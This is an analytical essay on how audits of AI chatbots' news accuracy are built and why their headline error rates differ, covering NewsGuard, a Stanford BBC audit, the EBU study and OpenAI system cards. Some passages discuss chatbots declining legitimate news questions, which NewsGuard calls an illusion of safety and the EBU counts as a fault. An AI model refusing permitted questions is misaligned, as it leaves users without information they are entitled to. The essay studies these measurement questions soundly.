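### Why the rate rose

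NewsGuard attributes the rise in repeated false claims from August 2024 to August 2025 to a trade-off. In 2024, many chatbots could not search the web and declined to answer questions about the news. A year later, they searched the web and answered every question, but some of what they found was propaganda. The Decoder quotes NewsGuard as saying that the older policy of refusing "created the illusion of safety but left users in the dark". NewsGuard's broader fail rate, which also counts non-answers, fell from 49% to 35% over the year.

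In August 2024 chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of all answers, which works out to about 26% when non-answers are excluded. If they had answered every prompt in 2025 and been no better or worse at spotting falsehoods, the overall rate would have risen to about 26%. Fewer refusals can therefore explain about half of the rise to 35%, assuming that the prompts they used to decline were no harder than the rest.

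NewsGuard suggests that chatbots repeat false claims because of the poor quality of the sources they now find. Their citations provide direct evidence for this. In August 2025, six of the ten chatbots repeated a story that the speaker of Moldova's parliament, Igor Grosu, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The story's makers had imitated a Romanian news outlet and used AI to fake Grosu's voice, and several of the chatbots linked to sites in the Pravda network. Copilot had stopped quoting those sites directly in March, according to The Decoder, but then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform.

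The results for individual chatbots fit the explanation less well. Claude gained web search in March 2025, but its rate was 10% in both Augusts. Perplexity's rate rose from 0% to 47%, even though it has searched the web since its launch in 2022. The web may have become more polluted, or Perplexity may have changed how it chooses pages. The harder claims in the second August could also account for some of the rise. Desmarais (2025) notes in *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* that NewsGuard offered no reason for the rise beyond pointing to users' complaints on Reddit.

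### What the 35% measures

NewsGuard's rate is the share of answers in which chatbots repeat a falsehood when someone asks about it, averaged over three phrasings. It does not measure how often chatbots get everyday news questions wrong. To estimate that, an auditor would need to know what share of people's news questions concern a falsehood in circulation. If it were one in 50, a rate of 35% would mean that chatbots repeated such falsehoods in 0.7% of their answers to news questions, not counting ordinary mistakes. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which reported on a similar test run with NewsGuard, Google called the queries "rare".

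The test also uses only false claims, so a chatbot that denied every story would get a perfect score, although it would be useless to anyone asking about a surprising event that had really happened. An auditor could detect such a chatbot by mixing in some true claims, which NewsGuard does not do.

NewsGuard describes the monitor as an audit of how chatbots handle provably false claims, and the press release that NewsGuard (2025) issued for the anniversary edition says that the 35% applies to questions about "controversial news topics". But neither its description of the method nor its FAQ warns readers against applying the rate to news questions in general. If anything, the FAQ encourages this by saying that the three kinds of prompt aim to reflect "the full spectrum of actual user behavior". The prompts may cover that range, but the average gives the three kinds equal weight, even though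 propagandists probably make up far less than a third of the people who ask chatbots about the news. The press release also says that chatbots gave "wrong answers 35 percent of the time", without repeating that the questions were about controversial topics.

Journalists loosened the wording further. Desmarais's article for Euronews claims in its headline that "1 in 3 AI answers are false", and its opening sentences repeat the claim that chatbots give users fake information in a third of their answers. Readers learn only near the end that NewsGuard built all the prompts around ten false claims and wrote some of the prompts to defeat the chatbots' safeguards. The incident tracker of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, includes an AI-generated summary, *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025), which says that leading chatbots provide false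 or misleading information "up to 40% of the time". The summary never mentions that the prompts were based on false claims, and 40% was not the maximum, since Pi's rate was 57%.

Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported the same results better, explaining the three kinds of prompt and the database of false claims before giving any figures. Some of NewsGuard's special audits have since made it easier to tell the kinds of prompt apart. Lin and Blachez report a rate of 24% in English and 33% in Mandarin for "typical user" prompts, which include the innocent and leading prompts but not the malign ones. The public page for the January 2026 monitor still gives a single figure for all three.

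## The case for scoring against an answer key: the Stanford audit

On 21 February 2026, six chatbots received a question about NASA's Artemis II mission. The agency had just completed a practice countdown, but it had cut short an earlier attempt that month. The question asked why, and offered five answers:

- (A) a mandatory quarantine for the crew
- (B) an interruption in the helium supply
- (C) bad weather at the Kennedy Space Center
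- (D) a hydrogen leak at the launch pad
- (E) faults in the Orion capsule's life support

Claude searched the web, found NASA's account of a hydrogen leak and chose D. A program then compared that letter with the answer key. An AI model had taken both the question and its answer from a BBC article. Nobody had to decide whether Claude's reply was balanced or left out anything important.

Researchers who favour this method think accuracy should mean agreement with a fact that anyone can check. Two journalists may disagree about whether a missing detail would mislead readers, so the error rate depends partly on who grades the answers. The Stanford team chose multiple choice because each question then has one verifiable answer, and a program can score thousands of replies in six languages by the same rule. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) also prefer short factual answers in *LiveNewsBench*,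 a Columbia University test of how well AI models search the web. They argue that tests of longer reports rely on subjective criteria such as insightfulness.

An answer key also suits very new questions, which a model cannot have memorized in training. Zhang and colleagues showed how much models can answer from memory by cutting off several models' web access and giving them FreshQA, a set of 600 questions whose wording stays the same while some of the answers change. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 74% right, but it got 20.5% on the Columbia team's own questions about events in November and December 2025. A good score on FreshQA is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot can find today's news.

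The method is also cheap. In *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an AI model turned one day's news into 2,350 multiple-choice questions, and writing and checking them cost $4.21.

### From weekly quizzes to daily questions

Scoring language models against an answer key predates ChatGPT. In June 2022, *RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) began giving models about 30 questions a week from the news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. Over the first year, GPT-3 combined with Google search did best, answering 66.5% correctly, while GPT-3 alone answered 44.9%. The researchers answered 300 of the questions themselves, using Google, and got 96.7% right.

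Kasai and colleagues also found that, when GPT-3 had to write its own answers, 34% of them in the first six weeks were wrong because the search had not found the right information, and 13% because GPT-3 had misread the search results. *NeoQA* (2025) extended the set of quizzes to September 2024 and found that models answering from memory did steadily worse on newer questions. Differences between the quizzes could account for some of that decline, but the trend was the same for every model.

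The Stanford team replaced the weekly quiz with 25 questions a day from each of six BBC services: US & Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, Gemini 3 Flash wrote questions from that day's articles, and six chatbots answered them at about 3 p.m. local time in each region. This produced 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers. The questions were about details that tend to appear only in the original article. None of the models had a training cutoff later than January 2025, more than a year before the test.

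On average the chatbots got 88.1% of the questions right, but *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues' summary of the audit, shows that the results varied widely.

| Chatbot | US & Canada | Hindi | All six services | Wrong answers out of 2,100 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 90.0% | 95.6% | 92 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9% | 86.0% | 95.0% | 105 |
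| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 132 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7% | 82.0% | 90.4% | 202 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 75.4% | 85.0% | 315 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3% | 54.6% | 69.0% | 651 |

GPT-4o mini, a small model that the team included as an older point of reference, gave about 43% of all the wrong answers. Without it, the error rate drops from 12% to about 8%, so including this one weak model accounts for about a third of the headline rate.

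Gemini 3 Flash came first on questions it had written itself. The team took steps to limit any advantage this gave and estimates that the remaining advantage is within about one percentage point. But Gemini 3 Flash beat Grok 4, which came second, by only 0.6 points, so that advantage could easily explain its lead.

### Finding the right page

By the team's rough sorting, retrieval failures caused more than 70% of the wrong answers, and only 49 of the 12,600 answers were wrong because a chatbot misread the correct source.

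Experiments that change what a chatbot can read provide better evidence. When the Stanford team ran four chatbots without web search, their accuracy on the US & Canada questions fell by between 31 percentage points (GPT-5) and 46 (Grok 4). Grok 4 went from about one error in 25 questions a day to about 12.

Li and colleagues did the reverse and gave models the article behind each question. Most models reached about 95%, including fairly small ones that had scored little better than chance from memory. The researchers then gave one small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the top three results from a search of the day's news. It got 93.5% right with a search method that matches keywords and 77.7% with one that uses a neural network to match meanings. The model and questions were the same, so the 16-point difference came from the search method alone. Names and dates are good search terms, which may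 be why keyword matching did so well on news.

The search-off test also casts doubt on the claim that these questions are too new for chatbots to have learned the answers. Without search, the four chatbots still got 51–61% right. Some of those were lucky guesses. If a chatbot knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random among five options on the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/5, so 51–61% accuracy implies a *k* of 39–51%. The true share is probably lower, because a chatbot can often rule out an option or two without knowing the answer, but the chatbots could evidently answer many of the questions without the day's news.

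One reason is that new articles contain old facts. OKBench's set for 26 February 2025 includes a question about the year Pope Francis had part of a lung removed (1957). Another reason is that a well-informed model can guess. When Zhang and colleagues asked which American agency had struck a dock in Venezuela, many leading models correctly inferred, without web access, that it was the CIA. Even so, the models in that study got only 3.5–21.5% of questions right from memory, because they had to write the answers themselves and most questions required facts from several articles.

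One remedy is to test recent news and background knowledge separately. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), a study of when models choose to search, pairs 200 questions about facts specific to news articles from November 2025 with 200 general questions on the same themes. An auditor with two such sets can tell how much of a score comes from background knowledge.

### The Hindi gap and the seafarers

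Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where accuracy averaged 79.3%, compared with 88.9–91.3% for the other five services. Excluding GPT-4o mini, Stanford HAI puts the error rate at about 16% in Hindi and 5–8% elsewhere.

The gap between Hindi and English probably comes more from search than from poor Hindi. With search switched off, the chatbots got close to 60% of the Hindi questions right, about as many as in English. Search helped them much less in Hindi, adding 15 points to GPT-5's score compared with 31 in English. The team suspects that search engines index Hindi pages poorly and struggle with Hindi spellings of names. The mix of stories also accounts for some of the gap, because BBC Hindi publishes more about local affairs, transport and education, topics on which chatbots do badly in every language. But the gap persists when the team compares like with like.

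All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have pushed English pages up the search results. But the Arabic, French, Russian and Turkish questions came from the same servers, and average accuracy on those was within 2.4 points of English. Location alone can't explain much of the gap for Hindi unless it affects Hindi far more than other languages.

Some of the gap may come from the answer key. On the question about India's share of the world's merchant mariners, the key used BBC Hindi's figure of 7%, so GPT-5's answer of 10% counted as wrong. The team calls this kind of error "source divergence".

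The 7% figure is open to challenge. *Maritime SheEO Conference* (2025), an October 2025 presentation by India's shipping regulator, the Directorate General of Shipping, puts India's share of the world's seafarers at about 12%. An industry report from July 2026 put the share at 12.16%, according to News On AIR's *India becomes world's second-largest supplier of seafarers* (2026), and at 6% in 2021, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Emerges As World's Second-largest Supplier Of Seafarers*. The BBC Hindi figure may therefore have been a few years old, or it may have rested on a different definition. A chatbot that gave the Indian government's figure would have been marked wrong, even though the question didn't specify that it wanted the BBC's.

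The Stanford team acknowledges that such answers could be defensible as general knowledge, and it gives credit for the right fact whichever source a chatbot uses. Claude got 90.4% right without ever linking to the BBC, which restricts AI crawlers.

Other divergences are plainly mistakes. One question, in Arabic, was how many residents the authorities had evacuated from the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir because of floods. The BBC Arabic article put the number at about 180,000, some 70% of the population. GPT-5 relied on reports of 50,000, probably an earlier count, and then picked the option of 10,000. Someone who asked it the same question in conversation would have been given less than a third of the real figure.

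Source divergence accounts for 490 wrong answers, or 3.9% of all answers. Even if every one of them were as excusable as a reply of 12% to the seafarers question, the error rate would fall only from 11.9% to 8.0%. Hindi would still be the weakest service, with its error rate falling from about 21% to about 13%. The rate for BBC Afrique, where source divergence caused a similar share of the errors, would fall from 11% to about 7%.

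### The same method, very different rates

If answer keys removed the auditor's discretion, audits that use them ought to get similar results. They don't.

| Test | Questions | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasai and colleagues | 1,470 from weekly quizzes, 2022–23, multiple choice | 39–45% | 27–67% |
| Li and colleagues | 2,350 from one day in March 2025, four options | 27–57% | 58–93% (one small model, various search methods) |
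| Suzgun and colleagues | 2,100 from February 2026, five options | 51–61% (four chatbots, English only) | 69–96% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 200 from late 2025, short written answers | 3.5–21.5% | 11–90% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest example of the problem. Using Anthropic's own web search, it got 90.4% right in the Stanford audit and 40% in the Columbia test, on news only a few months apart. That gap of about 50 percentage points is wider than the one between the BBC's and NewsGuard's headline error rates.

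Part of the difference comes from the questions. For the Columbia test, an AI model read roughly five articles on each event and wrote a question that required facts from more than one of them, and the chatbot had no options to choose from. When the Stanford team removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16–17 points. Part of the difference also comes from the search tool. When Zhang and colleagues connected the same Claude model to a search system they had built, its accuracy rose from 40% to 82%, but GPT-5.2 scored 90% with OpenAI's search and 74% with the researchers' system. Accuracy also varied with the number of searches. Claude scored 53.5% when the researchers allowed one search per question and 82% when they allowed five. They could not see how many searches the companies' own tools made, so they don't treat those results as a controlled comparison.

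An answer key determines how answers are marked, but the auditor still decides how hard the questions are and how the chatbot may look for the answers. A 12% error rate therefore depends on the questions chosen as much as on the chatbots.

### Errors that the key misses

The scoring program checks only the letter of the chosen answer, so it misses errors elsewhere in the reply. One Stanford question asked about the rate of gun licences in British Columbia. GPT-5 reported 357,053 licences and a population of 5,130,251, and gave the rate as about 6.05 per 100 people, when those numbers give 6.96. It then ruled out the other options and chose the right one, about 6,240 per 100,000. The reply got full marks despite the arithmetic error, but an EBU journalist would probably have marked it down.

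An answer key also fails to catch missing context and loaded wording. It would have passed ChatGPT's misleading reply about extreme weather, and most of the election answers that failed Forum AI's test only on lean or sources. Defenders of answer keys can reply that they never set out to measure these things, and the Stanford team says explicitly that multiple-choice accuracy does not translate directly into the quality of open-ended conversation. That defence is fair, but it means the 12% estimates only how often chatbots miss the one fact in question, not how often their news answers contain errors.

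Answer keys also contain mistakes. The Stanford team found and corrected four faulty entries among its 2,100 questions, including two with duplicate options, and reports that this changed the marks of fewer than 30 answers. It left a handful of doubtful cases alone. One question asked for the budget per episode of the Canadian television series *Heated Rivalry*. The article gave the figure as "less than C$5m", but the correct option was C$5m exactly. Claude was marked wrong for choosing C$3.6m, which is less than C$5m, although the article gave 3.6 million as the equivalent in US dollars. In another case, the BBC had written that *Dawson's Creek* averaged about six million viewers. Grok calculated an average of 4.95 million from Wikipedia's figures for each season and answered five million. This was marked wrong, though it may have been the more careful answer.

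For the Columbia test, a researcher rejected about 15% of the machine-written questions that had already passed every automatic check. Zhang and colleagues found that the human check hardly affected the results, since scores on the full set of 340 questions were within about five points of scores on the 200 human-approved ones. But the full set includes those 200. On the other 140, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy works out to about 73%, compared with 60.5% on the approved questions, so the check may matter more for individual models than the researchers suggest.

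For OKBench, volunteers judged 92% of the questions clear and found that every answer in a sample of 100 matched the source article. This suggests that the AI model wrote the key accurately, but not that the articles were right. OKBench's list of outlets includes RT, the Russian state broadcaster. If RT published a false claim, it could become the correct answer, and a chatbot that relied on better reporting would be marked wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system could spread misinformation this way. The Stanford audit runs less of a risk because it uses only the BBC, but that means it tests chatbots on a single well-known publisher.

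Facts also change after the auditor has written the key. Zhang and colleagues told their question-writing model to avoid answers that might change, which rules out much of what people want to know about a developing story. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) describes another solution, in which each question comes with a short program that fetches the correct answer from a website at the moment of the test. This works for things like daily statistics, but it would be much harder for the number of people missing after a flood, because the auditor would first have to decide whose count to believe.

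The Stanford audit also has no human baseline. The team could not organize people to answer the questions on the same day as the chatbots, so nobody knows how a careful reader with a search engine would have scored. The 96.7% that Kasai and colleagues scored is a poor substitute, because they were answering quizzes written for the general public. Many of the Stanford questions depend on a detail from one article, and a person who searched for India's share of the world's seafarers might well have answered 12%.

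## What counts as an error

An answer key makes errors easy to count, because the chatbot either picked the right fact or it didn't. An auditor who grades the whole reply must decide how serious a fault has to be to count, which kinds of fault to include, and how to treat replies in which the chatbot declines to answer. The EBU published the raw counts behind its 45% rate, so anyone can recalculate it with different criteria.

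### Six error rates from the same answers

The EBU's journalists graded 2,709 answers to the core questions. On general factual accuracy, they found significant inaccuracies in 464 answers (17.1%), of which 135 were from ChatGPT, 124 from Copilot, 94 from Gemini and 111 from Perplexity. They found only minor inaccuracies in another 840, so 1,304 answers (48.1%) had a factual error of some size.

The table sets these two rates beside four others that an auditor could have reported from the same grades.

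| What the auditor counts | Answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Significant inaccuracy in reproducing the broadcaster's own reporting | 288 | 11% |
| Significant factual inaccuracy | 464 | 17% |
| Significant factual inaccuracy or misquotation | about 540 | 20% |
| Significant issue on any of the five criteria | about 1,220 | 45% |
| Factual inaccuracy of any size | 1,304 | 48% |
| Issue of any size on any criterion | about 2,190 | 81% |

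The EBU gives only percentages for three of the rows, so the answer counts in those rows are approximate. The journalists chose "don't know" on accuracy for 41 answers, which count as passes in the table. If all 41 were failures, the 17% would become 19%.

The 20% rate includes significant misquotations, which appeared in 128 answers. Adding those to the 464 gives 592, or 22%, so roughly 50 answers must have failed on both questions for the combined rate to be 20%. Significant misquotations appeared in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained a quotation, but in less than 5% of all answers. A politician worried about being misquoted would care more about the 12%, because it leaves out answers that quoted no one.

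The 11% rate comes from a follow-up question. When journalists found a significant inaccuracy, they recorded whether the chatbot had misreported their own broadcaster's work, and in 288 answers it had. The press release claims that chatbots misrepresent news content 45% of the time, and this rate is the closest measure in the data to that claim. The journalists also linked 87 answers with misquotations and 107 that blurred opinion and fact to their broadcaster's content, and found 141 that attributed editorial judgements to the broadcaster. Together these groups contain at most 623 answers, or 23%, since some answers may appear in more than one group. Including the answers in which Gemini credited broadcasters with claims it had found elsewhere would raise the figure, but the EBU counts those as sourcing errors.

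A change of definition also changes which chatbot looks worst.

| Chatbot | Significant factual inaccuracy | Factual inaccuracy of any size | Significant issue on any criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20% | 51% | 36% |
| Copilot | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| Gemini | 14% | 50% | 76% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 46% | 30% |

Gemini had the fewest answers with significant factual inaccuracies but by far the most with a significant issue of any type. Its lead over Perplexity on inaccuracies could be due to chance, but its lead over ChatGPT is too large for that. Gemini loses this advantage when misquotations also count, because it misquoted people more often than the others did.

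Journalists who covered the audit often missed these distinctions. The trade site Journalism.co.uk ran the headline *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. The article was about the 45% figure, but the headline happens to be true because 48% of answers had an inaccuracy of some size. Tsimitakis (2025) wrote in *AI Assistants Threaten News Integrity and Public Trust, Major Study Finds* that 45% of answers had accuracy issues and that 20% were "completely unreliable". The 20% are answers with at least one significant inaccuracy or misquotation, and much of the rest of such an answer may be correct.

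### How a composite rate is built

The rates for the five criteria (31%, 20%, 14%, 6% and 6%) are not enough to calculate the 45%, because it also depends on how often the faults occur in the same answers.

If every answer that failed on another criterion had also failed on sourcing, the composite would be 31%, the rate for sourcing alone. If no answer had failed on more than one criterion, it would be the sum of the five rates, 77%. If the faults had occurred independently of each other, the share of answers with none of them would be the product of the five pass rates, and the composite would be

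1 − (0.69 × 0.80 × 0.86 × 0.94 × 0.94) ≈ 58%.

The observed rate is 45%, so faults tend to occur together. Some of this is to be expected, because a chatbot that relies on a poor page may get a fact wrong, repeat the page's slant and give the reader a useless link. The graders may also have contributed. A strict journalist will mark more faults on every criterion than a lenient one, which would produce some overlap even if the chatbots' faults were unrelated.

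When a composite error measure has a low threshold, most answers fail. Of the answers the EBU assessed, 56% had a fault of any size in sourcing, 48% in factual accuracy, 45% in context, 24% in separating opinion from fact and about 16% in editorialization. If these faults were independent, more than 90% of answers would have at least one, and the actual figure is 81%. A rate that high makes it hard to tell a good chatbot from a bad one.

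By coincidence, an auditor who ignored accuracy and sourcing and counted only answers with missing context, however slight, would also have reported the EBU's headline rate of 45%.

### Wrong answers and wrong claims

If a chatbot gets 1% of its claims wrong, makes 30 claims per answer, and its errors are independent, about 26% of its answers (1 − 0.99³⁰) will contain at least one error. Someone could truthfully describe this chatbot as 99% accurate or as wrong in about a quarter of its answers.

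OpenAI measured both rates on the same answers for the GPT-5 system card, the document on safety and performance tests it published with the model in August 2025. It used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations on all subjects, not only news. An AI grader with web access checked the claims in each answer, and people who checked the same claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. A chart in the card, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives the results for two versions of GPT-5 and two older models.

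| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

GPT-4o averaged 6.8 correct claims per answer, about 87% of the total, so an average answer contained about 7.8 claims, one of them wrong. If the wrong claims had been spread at random, about 66% of answers would have contained at least one. The 20.6% figure is much lower, partly because it leaves out minor errors, which the claim-level rate includes, and probably also because errors cluster in some answers. The chart is not detailed enough to separate the two effects.

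The measure used also affects how much progress OpenAI can report. Compared with GPT-4o, the main version of GPT-5 made 26% fewer wrong claims, but 44% fewer of its answers had a major error. The model o3 did very slightly better than GPT-4o per claim and slightly worse per answer, perhaps because its answers contained about one more claim. According to the newsletter karozieminski, OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.5 system card that the model's individual claims were right about 23% more often than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because each answer included more facts.

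Claim-level error rates also depend on how the grader divides answers into claims. A grader could treat "Leo XIV, who was elected in May 2025, is the pope" as one claim or two. Splitting answers finely adds many trivial claims that are nearly always true, which lowers the error rate, so the same model can get very different scores. In the chart above, the thinking version of GPT-5 made errors in 4.5% of its claims and major errors in 4.8% of its answers. The news site AIgazine, reporting on OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.2, gives the same version 1.1% and 7.3%. The claim-level rate fell by about three quarters while the answer-level rate rose, most likely because OpenAI changed the prompts, the grader or the way it divided answers into claims.

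News auditors mostly report response-level rates, which the formula helps to compare. The Stanford audit checked one fact per answer and found that chatbots got it wrong 12% of the time. If a chatbot put five such facts into an answer, 1 − 0.88⁵, or 47%, of its answers would contain an error, close to the EBU's 48% rate for inaccuracies of any size. The two audits used different questions and products, so the close match is partly luck, but 12% and 48% can both be right.

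The formula also gives a rough test of whether long answers explain a bad score. Forum AI found at least one error in 9% of ChatGPT's answers and 41% of Claude's. If both chatbots had the same error rate per claim, Claude's answers would need about 5.6 times as many claims as ChatGPT's to produce that gap (ln(1 − 0.41) / ln(1 − 0.09)). That seems too many, so Claude probably did make more errors per claim in this test. If its answers were longer, though, the difference per claim was smaller than the headline figures suggest.

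An auditor can also check for only one particular error, as NewsGuard does when it tests whether a chatbot repeats a given falsehood. For its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI used both approaches on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, rerunning them with the new model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger version, made slightly fewer errors overall than GPT-5.5 but was significantly less likely to repeat the error the user had flagged. Tracking only the flagged errors would have made the improvement look much larger than it was. The same could happen with a chatbot that learned to recognize popular rumours but kept making ordinary mistakes.

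OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers that contain an error. OpenAI measured both on prompts it selected because models are likely to get them wrong, and it warns against reading the figures as everyday error rates.

### Counting a refusal

How an auditor treats non-answers can change both the size of an error rate and the direction of a trend. The table shows the results of six editions of NewsGuard's monitor when non-answers are counted as harmless, left out, or counted as failures.

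| Edition | False claims, as a share of all answers | False claims, excluding non-answers | False claims plus non-answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 42% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 26% | 49% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 23% | 38% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 31% | 46% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 35% | 35% |

The July 2024 rates come from NewsGuard's counts of 90 false claims and 88 non-answers among 300 answers.

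Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of all responses that repeated a false claim nearly doubled, the share among prompts the chatbots answered rose by about a third, and NewsGuard's broader fail rate fell by more than a quarter. Chatbots therefore got much worse, somewhat worse or considerably better, depending on the measure.

These figures don't show whether chatbots became worse at recognizing falsehoods, because nobody knows what they would have said in 2024 if they had answered every prompt. Their rate would have been between 18%, if they had refuted the claim in every case where they declined, and 49%, if they had repeated it in all of them. To match the 2025 rate of 35%, they would have had to repeat the claim in about 55% of those cases (17 of every 31). That is much higher than the 26% on the prompts they did answer, but they may have declined the prompts on which they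 had the least information.

NewsGuard's *September 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) shows more clearly how non-answers can change a headline rate. The chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time, the same as in August, but the fail rate, which also counts non-answers, fell by more than ten percentage points because they declined to answer less often. The US broadcaster VOA then mistakenly reported the 38.33% fail rate as the share of non-answers, which was 20.33%. NewsGuard's *October 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) reported a fail rate of 46.33%, and nearly all of the increase came from false claims.

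NewsGuard has not always treated refusals as failures. In an earlier audit of 19 Russian falsehoods, which Axios covered, it graded chatbots "No Misinformation" whether they avoided the question or refuted the claim. It also used a middle grade that the monitor does not have, "Repeats with Caution", for answers that repeated the falsehood with a caveat.

Each way of counting refusals suits a different purpose. The share of all prompts suits an election official who wants to know how far chatbots spread a rumour, because a refusal doesn't spread it. The combined rate is better for a voter who wants to know whether the rumour is true, because a refusal doesn't help them. The rate among answered prompts suits a reader who already has an answer and wants to know how far to trust it.

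OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses two of the company's own models to argue for counting refusals separately from errors. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and the small thinking version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly. But o4-mini declined 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while the GPT-5 model declined 52% and got 26% wrong. Among the questions each model answered, the error rates were 76% and 54%. OpenAI argues that errors are worse than abstentions, and for news that is usually right, because a wrong answer, unlike a refusal, gives people no reason to look elsewhere.

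The EBU audit's headline rate would still be 45%, to the nearest whole number, if it counted every refusal as a failure, because chatbots refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. The EBU and BBC toolkit does list refusing legitimate news questions as a fault, so the broadcasters' definition of a bad answer is wider than the one they used to calculate that rate.

A chatbot can also avoid a question by denying its premise. When Finland's Yle asked Gemini why NASA astronauts were stuck in space, Gemini replied that they had not been, and suggested that the user was thinking of a science fiction film. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams had spent just over nine months on the International Space Station after a fault in their spacecraft extended an eight-day trip. Portugal's RTP got a very similar reply. Such a reply looks like a correction, so an auditor has to know the facts of the story to recognize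 the error.

### Whether small faults and missing context belong in the rate

Forum AI argues that small errors should count because they add up. When comparing childcare costs across countries, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all made the United States look like more of an outlier than it is, by overstating American costs, understating foreign ones or misreading international benchmarks. An auditor who looked at each mistake separately might accept them all, but together they would give the reader an exaggerated picture. Users would rarely notice other errors in the same audit, such as giving a market date that was off by one day or confusing the return since January with the return over twelve months.

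Some apparently small errors also matter a great deal to the people they concern. One BBC question was about Peter Sullivan, a British man whose murder conviction was quashed after he had spent more than 38 years in prison. According to ChatGPT, Merseyside Police reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while the appeal was underway. Most readers would hardly notice the difference, but the BBC's journalist called the answer "materially unfair" to the police and said it would lead to an editorial complaint.

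However, a rate that includes every slip gives a share price that is off by a few dollars the same weight as an answer that names the wrong pope. Such a rate can also favour vague answers. A chatbot that says premiums in Arkansas are "rising sharply" can't get the percentage wrong, so it will score better than one that tries to give the figure, even though its answer is less useful. The low threshold does require less judgement from graders, who only have to decide whether a statement is wrong, not whether the mistake would mislead anyone.

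There is a stronger case for counting missing context as an error, at least sometimes. After the earthquake in Myanmar, Gemini's answer to Spain's RTVE was that the United States Geological Survey had initially estimated that the death toll could exceed 10,000. RTVE's journalists pointed out that the survey's model gave a 35% probability of a toll between 10,000 and 100,000. Gemini's statement was not false, but a reader who did not know the probability could easily have taken a possibility for a prediction. When missing context leaves people believing something untrue, it has the same effect as a factual error and should count as one in an accuracy rate.

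Other omissions only leave the reader less well informed. When Italy's Rai asked Copilot about the salvage of the superyacht Bayesian, the answer did not mention that a diver had died during the preparations almost a month earlier or that the work had been badly delayed. An editor would want those facts in the story, but someone who asked a brief question about the salvage might not need them, and it would be odd to call the answer inaccurate for leaving them out.

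The EBU's context grade covers both kinds of omission, and its published counts do not separate them. About 540 answers had a significant accuracy problem, and 376 had a significant context problem. If all of the context problems were misleading and none were in answers that already had an accuracy problem, the error rate would rise from 20% to about 34%. The share of answers that could seriously mislead a reader, by what they say or by what they omit, is therefore between 20% and 34%.

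Penalties for missing context also favour long answers, while accuracy rates calculated per answer favour short ones. Copilot had significant context problems in 23% of its answers, compared with about 10% for each of the others. Sweden's SVT thought this was probably because Copilot gave the shortest answers of the four. Copilot also had a slightly lower rate of factual inaccuracies of any size than the others. Making its answers longer to improve the context score would give it more chances to get a fact wrong. OpenAI corrects for length in its tests of health answers by deducting points from those over 2,000 characters, because long answers have more opportunities to meet the graders' criteria. News auditors could more simply publish the average number of claims per answer beside the error rate.

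The best definition depends on who is using the figure. Someone who looks up a single name or date needs to know how often chatbots get that kind of fact wrong, so a claim-level rate or a rate scored against an answer key comes closest. Someone who forwards a whole answer to a colleague passes on every mistake in it, so the share of answers with a significant inaccuracy is a better guide. A composite score suits a newsroom considering publishing chatbot summaries under its own name.

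A composite error rate is a poor guide on its own to whether chatbots are improving. The BBC's composite fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds of testing six months apart, but accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%. Problems with context fell from 22% to 13%, and confusion of opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. Gemini and Copilot became more accurate over that period, but ChatGPT and Perplexity did not.

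## Which questions are asked

The EBU's 45% is an average over 30 questions, and the chatbots did much worse on some than on others. The EBU ranked the questions by the share of answers with a significant issue, not counting sourcing issues. The table shows the top and bottom of the ranking.

| Hardest questions | Answers with a significant issue | Easiest questions | Answers with a significant issue |
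|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Trump is starting a trade war | 48% | Number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup | 9% |
| Death toll of the Myanmar earthquake | 47% | Elon Musk's birthplace | 14% |
| Reason for the US bombing of Yemen | 46% | Reason NASA's astronauts got stuck in space | 16% |
| Trump's method of calculating his tariffs | 46% | Zelensky's reason for not wearing suits | 16% |
| Whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator | 40% | Trump's reason for wanting Greenland | 16% |
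| Whether climate change is getting better | 38% | Whether Türkiye belongs to the EU | 18% |

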